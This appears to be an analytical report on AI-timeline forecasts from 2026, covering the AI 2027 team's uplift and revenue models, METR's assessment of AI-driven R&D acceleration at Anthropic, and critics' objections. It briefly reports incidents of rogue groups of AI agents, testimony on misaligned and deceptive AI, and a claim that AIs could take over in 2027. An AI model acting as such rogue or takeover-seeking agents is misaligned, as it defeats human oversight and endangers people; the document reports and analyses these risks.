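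5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

| Assumption | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

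The requirement for an AC matters much less with the new method than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays the forecast by less than four months. In the winter, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether an AC needed a time horizon of 3 years or 125, a gap of more than five doublings. The new forecast depends most on how much AI helps today, and the evidence puts that anywhere from almost nothing to fourfold.

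The full model gives an earlier date than this sum because uplift grows faster as AIs approach the last coding tasks, and because AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. According to a reader quoting the team's website, Kokotajlo's median from the uplift version was October 2027, and he gave that version about half the weight in his overall forecast.

Another reader doubted that uplift measures the right thing, because a company still needs a programmer who works twenty times faster and can dismiss its programmers only when AI works without them. An author answered that AIs are taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair guide to how close they are to doing all of it. The reader replied that planning a new component is different from writing one that a programmer has already planned, and that top coders might get well past an uplift of 32 before any manager was ready to give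 the whole job to an AI.

Halstead raised the related possibility that companies will find their AIs' honesty and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill. That has presumably held uplift back already, but the trend would slow if it became the main limit.

### Extrapolating revenue

The other new method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The team related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC.

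They used the index instead of the calendar so that the forecast would change with the speed of AI progress. If companies build datacentres more slowly, for example, the index rises more slowly and so does projected revenue. They did not expect the tenfold growth to last, and took five- to sevenfold a year as the current rate.

Readers trusted this method least. A company can sell more of the same AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and competition could hold revenue down while AI kept improving. One reader also thought much of the revenue came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. The team acknowledged that revenue depends on more than AI's ability, and gave uplift the most weight.

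### The August medians

All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which surprised the team. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. He also set his forecast a month earlier than the model's, because progress at 75% of the scenario's pace pointed to mid-2027.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each and all three use the model's projections of computing power and staff. The team admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift numbers.

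| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median for an AC | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians had moved about half a year since April. The forecasters disagreed far more about late dates than early ones. Lifland and Halstead both made their forecasts later than the model's to allow for things it might be missing. Halstead got a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had.

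According to the reader who had quoted the website, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was now November 2028, earlier than his April median of around mid-2029. But his most likely year had moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Both shifts can happen at once if a forecaster becomes more confident that the date falls in the middle of the range.

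The team also changed how its model handles takeoff. The earlier version ignored the time a company needs to train a model with a better training method after discovering it. Including this time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested a faster takeoff, because Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on the organisation's tests of research taste. The tests cover only tasks with checkable answers, but they were among the first direct measurements of an ability the team had previously estimated from games and other tests. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AIs gain research taste.

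### If nobody slows down

The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. From then on, every date assumes that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it. The team admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the authors had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

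So Kokotajlo's August forecast of an even chance of an AC by November 2027 assumed that governments would not cause a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds by a certain date if nobody slows down, and also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule that date out. The overall chance by that date is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the date with even odds is later. The team did not publish its own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. The new condition also makes the April and August medians harder to compare, because it could account for part of any difference between them.

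The authors did want a slowdown, and in July they had published a proposal for one, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Despite its title, it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and their agreement delays it by ten years. The 2030 date is the one to compare with the forecasts. It is earlier than Lifland could have expected in August, when he gave only even odds of an AC by the start of 2030.

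In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that the plan depends on joint regulation with China, because American officials in the scenario fear that China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone. Each country would check that the other was complying. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that outsiders could check their work. Larsen wanted the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

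A reader of the announcement doubted that such a delay would hold, because limits on large datacentres would not stop researchers from discovering and publishing a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted restrictions on sharing research too. Another commenter replied that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

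On 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026) made the case to the US Senate for slowing down. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that AIs already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were now trying to automate the rest of AI research. He guessed there was about a 50% chance they would succeed by the end of 2028.

The Senate figure was for "the whole research process", while the November 2027 median he had given six weeks earlier was for automating coding, so the new figure was not a retreat from the earlier one. It is closer to a forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, for which the August update gave a median of December 2028. His remark about code also does not mean that an AC already existed, because a company whose AIs write nearly all its code may still need people to decide what to build and to check the result.

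*On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) gave some measures of how fast this was changing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AIs, testified to the same subcommittee. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it run 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The speed-ups were on a single narrow task, so they don't show how much faster a whole company would work.

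Kokotajlo asked the senators for much more openness. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue groups of AI agents, with only six days on site. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for research and development, and he suggested cutting that to roughly 10%. To tell whether the companies were really slowing down, he proposed checking whether their progress towards automated research fell below its trend.

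## November 2026: the forecasts return to 2027

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after the team's August forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Several things had changed their minds, most importantly an investigation of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier.

### What METR found at Anthropic

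For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) pointed out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

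Even so, outsiders had never seen so much of a leading company's research. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public had until then depended mainly on the companies for such details. Anthropic was about to go public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called during METR's visit for the whole industry to slow down.

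METR's main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI 2027 team had used in August to forecast from revenue. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that the index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, on the same scale, so researchers can compare models that took different tests.

Anthropic's best score had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

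The result depends on the models and assumptions used. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that newer, unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thought the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but that the unreleased models made that reading untenable.

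The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, on which Anthropic's models have less and less room to improve. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the same difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

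Progress was already fast during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did very little AI research in 2024, so it can't have caused most of that speedup. A second near-doubling of the pace therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is now responsible.

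METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. It guessed that AI's share was perhaps 80% by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change. Other causes had probably contributed as well when the acceleration began in late 2025.

新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes some of the ways AI helps the researchers METR interviewed. One said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that he was willing to try more of them now that AI did that work. Others had AIs watch over running experiments, and someone would give ten ideas at once to a group of agents. But AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, where researchers reported only "signs of life".

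Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, evidence about training compute and details of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't check this. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

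### From 1.9 to 1.7

The AI 2027 team wanted to know how much faster AI alone was making progress. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, the extra speed is 0.9. AI's share of that is 80%:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The table repeats this calculation for other values of METR's two estimates. METR said AI caused "a majority" of the acceleration, so the last column uses the lowest share that fits that description.

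| Overall pace | Basis | Pace due to AI, at 80% | Pace due to AI, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate from the index | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The lower figures would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. The 1.7 shocked the AI 2027 team because even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching it by November was less than 4%. The team accepted that there was much less public evidence for the 1.7 than for the 1.9, which readers can check against a published graph.

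To compare the figure with the story, the team reproduced the course of AI 2027 with its model. In that reconstruction, AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast in about April 2027, so reality was five months ahead of the story. In February the team had graded a closely related measure, the progress multiplier, at only 17% of the story's pace, and it had looked like the part of the forecast that was furthest behind.

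The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. A pace of 1.7 is not a progress multiplier of 1.7, because the multiplier counts only better algorithms. If algorithms and computing power each supply half of normal progress, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

OpenBrain's multiplier passes 2.4 around the start of 2027, as Agent-2 replaces Agent-1. This simple calculation gives a real lead of about two months. The rest of the five months probably comes from the time the company needs to train a model with a better algorithm after discovering it.

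### How fast the researchers would have to work

Doubling a company's progress takes far more than doubling its staff's output, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted version.

If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allowed for a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so she used a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

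speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra chips, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs even more labour to maintain the new speed. Cotra estimated an uplift of roughly ten, which she compared to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for each day outside.

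Anthropic's staff reported something similar. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to say how much the latest model sped up their work. By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached a factor of 12.

METR had good reason to give these polls little weight. In an earlier survey write-up, METR (2026) had warned that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. Records of actual output are better evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and a twofold uplift is still far below a twelvefold one.

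Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the documents for its share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already met it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

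### The update of 10 November

The update's six authors all now thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. As in August, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development down by much. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

This was a much bigger change for some authors than for others. Kokotajlo had given even odds of an SAR before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier. Lifland had given even odds of an automated coder, a weaker AI than an SAR, by January 2030. His SAR median must have been later than that, so it moved more than two years earlier in under three months. His new SAR median was earlier than his April 2025 median for a superhuman coder, so he was now more confident in the story's year than when he helped write the story.

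The authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 range from 35% to 65%, so they disagree about whether it is more likely than not. An estimate of 35% implies a median in 2028 or later. Kokotajlo's figure in August was 23%, well below the lowest of the new estimates.

The team published in a hurry because it considered the news urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It argued that companies were not on track to align an SAR, and that China could probably steal the method for training one and perhaps the model itself. The team wanted the whole industry to pause, followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo wrote on X that the forecast left him afraid, sad and angry.

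### The methods and their dates

The team dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | AI speeds up research no further |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed correctly |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 | AI speeds up research no further |
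| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Better software alone can cause an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is right apart from its inputs |

The first method is a simplified version of the team's full model. It projects that AIs will keep improving at their recent rate until their research taste is good enough for an SAR. It gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The rate stays constant throughout, so the early date comes entirely from how high the rate already is.

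The extrapolation of staff reports gives the latest date, mid-2028. That may be too late, because this method, like the first, leaves out the extra speed that further automation would bring, and the team thought uplift might grow faster than exponentially. But the staff may exaggerate, in which case the true date would be even later.

Anthropic had also published a graph showing how its research tasks were moving from lower to higher levels of automation. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the work by the middle of 2027 and might be close to doing all of it by the end of the year. Like any count of tasks, this method doesn't measure difficulty, and the tasks left for last may be the hardest.

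If METR's uplift estimate is right, each new point on the index has recently added more uplift than earlier points did. For the index method, the team assumed that this effect would keep growing steadily. If the staff reports are accurate, the method predicts an SAR in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the present speed-up happened within twelve months, so the growth is steeper and the predicted date moves up to July.

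In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements can lead to further improvements without more chips. Economists had been arguing about whether they can since before AI 2027 came out, so the model is better evidence about how fast an intelligence explosion would be than about whether one will happen.

The earliest date came from the team's own model. The authors kept its equations and input ranges, ran it many times, and selected the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In half the selected runs, an SAR arrives by February 2027, three months after the update.

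Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but here it relies on the model's least typical runs. Fewer than 4% of runs of Kokotajlo's August version would reach 1.7 by November. In the median case among those runs, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings in the December 2025 model, AIs reached that level in May 2030.

METR's interviews fit poorly with such a large jump, because AI was not yet making very significant contributions by itself to the most important research. A company could also reach 1.7 without good taste, for example if its AIs wrote code and ran experiments far more usefully than the model allows. The filter would still count the 1.7 as evidence of good taste and predict an SAR very soon.

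The team tried a second filter, which also required AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later because progress in these runs was accelerating less sharply. Even so, the part of the speed that AI adds grows from 0.2 to 0.7 times the normal pace in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, overall progress would be about 3.5 times as fast as normal by May 2027. This prediction rests on only two uncertain estimates, but people can test it within months.

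Nearly all of these methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, and several depend directly on METR's estimate. If METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI, most of the dates would move later.

### Why the model missed it

The authors also looked into why their model had been so wrong. They considered poor inputs and structural faults, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion.

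One of their main suspicions concerned how the model treats coding by AIs that are close to being automated coders. In the December 2025 version, most of the benefit of automating coding came when the last few tasks were automated, so a small error in estimating how many tasks today's AIs can do would greatly change the estimate of how much those AIs help.

The cause matters for the forecast. If AIs are better at coding than the model assumed, they could be speeding up research a great deal while still lacking the taste of an SAR, but if they already have more taste than the team thought, they are close to an SAR. METR's figure for the overall pace can't be used to tell these two causes apart.

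### Four objections from Tadepalli

Karthik Tadepalli had earlier estimated that AI progress was only just near the point of sustaining itself. He at first largely agreed with METR, but changed his mind within about two weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that people were moving their forecasts too quickly.

Tadepalli's first objection was about what happens after an SAR. METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will do this, but they doubt that an AI that excels at AI research will quickly learn everything else, because it may have to wait for data from the outside world. METR's findings are not evidence for or against such a delay. Tadepalli was undecided himself, but he thought people who had expected the delay had no new reason to change their minds.

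This weakens the forecast for TED-AI but doesn't affect the one for an SAR. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the move from AI research to other mental work as a small step without properly justifying it. The forecast gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If an SAR arrives in 2027, that step could take at most a year for TED-AI to arrive by then.

The next objection was that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli thought computing power for experiments had almost certainly grown faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more chips. He used a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the growth rate of this computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

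That effect alone would not overturn METR's estimate, because it explains only 0.24 of the extra 0.9. The remaining 0.66, which covers AI and everything else, is close to the 0.72 that the AI 2027 team attributed to AI. But Tadepalli expected experimental computing power to matter roughly as much as AI. If the two contributed equally to the extra speed, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.45 instead of 1.7.

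If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused some of that growth too. Separating the effect of chips from the effect of AI still matters for a forecast, because AI can keep getting better at research through software alone, while a company can't increase its supply of chips faster and faster for long.

Tadepalli's third objection was that nobody should believe the staff polls. He had previously used an uplift of 7, well below the reported 12, to show that AI could explain a pace of about 1.6. He calculated that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to keep its best AI models. He suspected that few people at the company would agree to that.

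The figure for researchers follows from a common assumption that adding people helps less than making them faster. If making everyone 7 times faster helps as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people, then 1/49 of the staff, or about 2%, could do as much work with AI as the full staff did without it.

OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, a team with 60% of its people has to work 1/√0.6, or about 1.3, times as fast to keep up. With that uplift, Greenblatt's model gives an overall pace of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli thought the true figure was slightly higher.

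The survey is a useful check because people have to think about what they would give up instead of naming an impressive multiple. But it probably underestimates AI's total help, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model and the answers leave out whatever it contributed. The researchers also worked at a different company, which may have benefited less from AI.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence was Google DeepMind's progress. He had dismissed the company as a contender, assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better AIs to help with their research. Then its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. If DeepMind caught up with weaker AI helpers, the quality of those helpers can't be what determines which company leads at present. He conceded that DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models. Its progress is also compatible with AI greatly speeding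 up research at every company, as long as no company gains much more speed than the others.

The update had already acknowledged that self-reported uplift might be too high. Dropping the method that relies most on self-reports would not have made the forecast later, because that method gave the latest date. The other objections are harder to answer in public, since Anthropic removed the evidence that would show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

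### How other forecasters reacted

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the team had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. A small change in how fast an exponential process accelerates can move its end point a long way, and plans that work only for 2027 would fail if AI took longer.

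He was also unimpressed by how surprised people were. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for some time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the AI 2027 team's update, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. He thought most people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

Mowshowitz thought it realistic but unlikely that humanity would pass a point of no return in 2027. He also reported on an interview in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, between May and November 2027. Christiano called for a pause. AI 2027 places the point of no return in December of that year. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.
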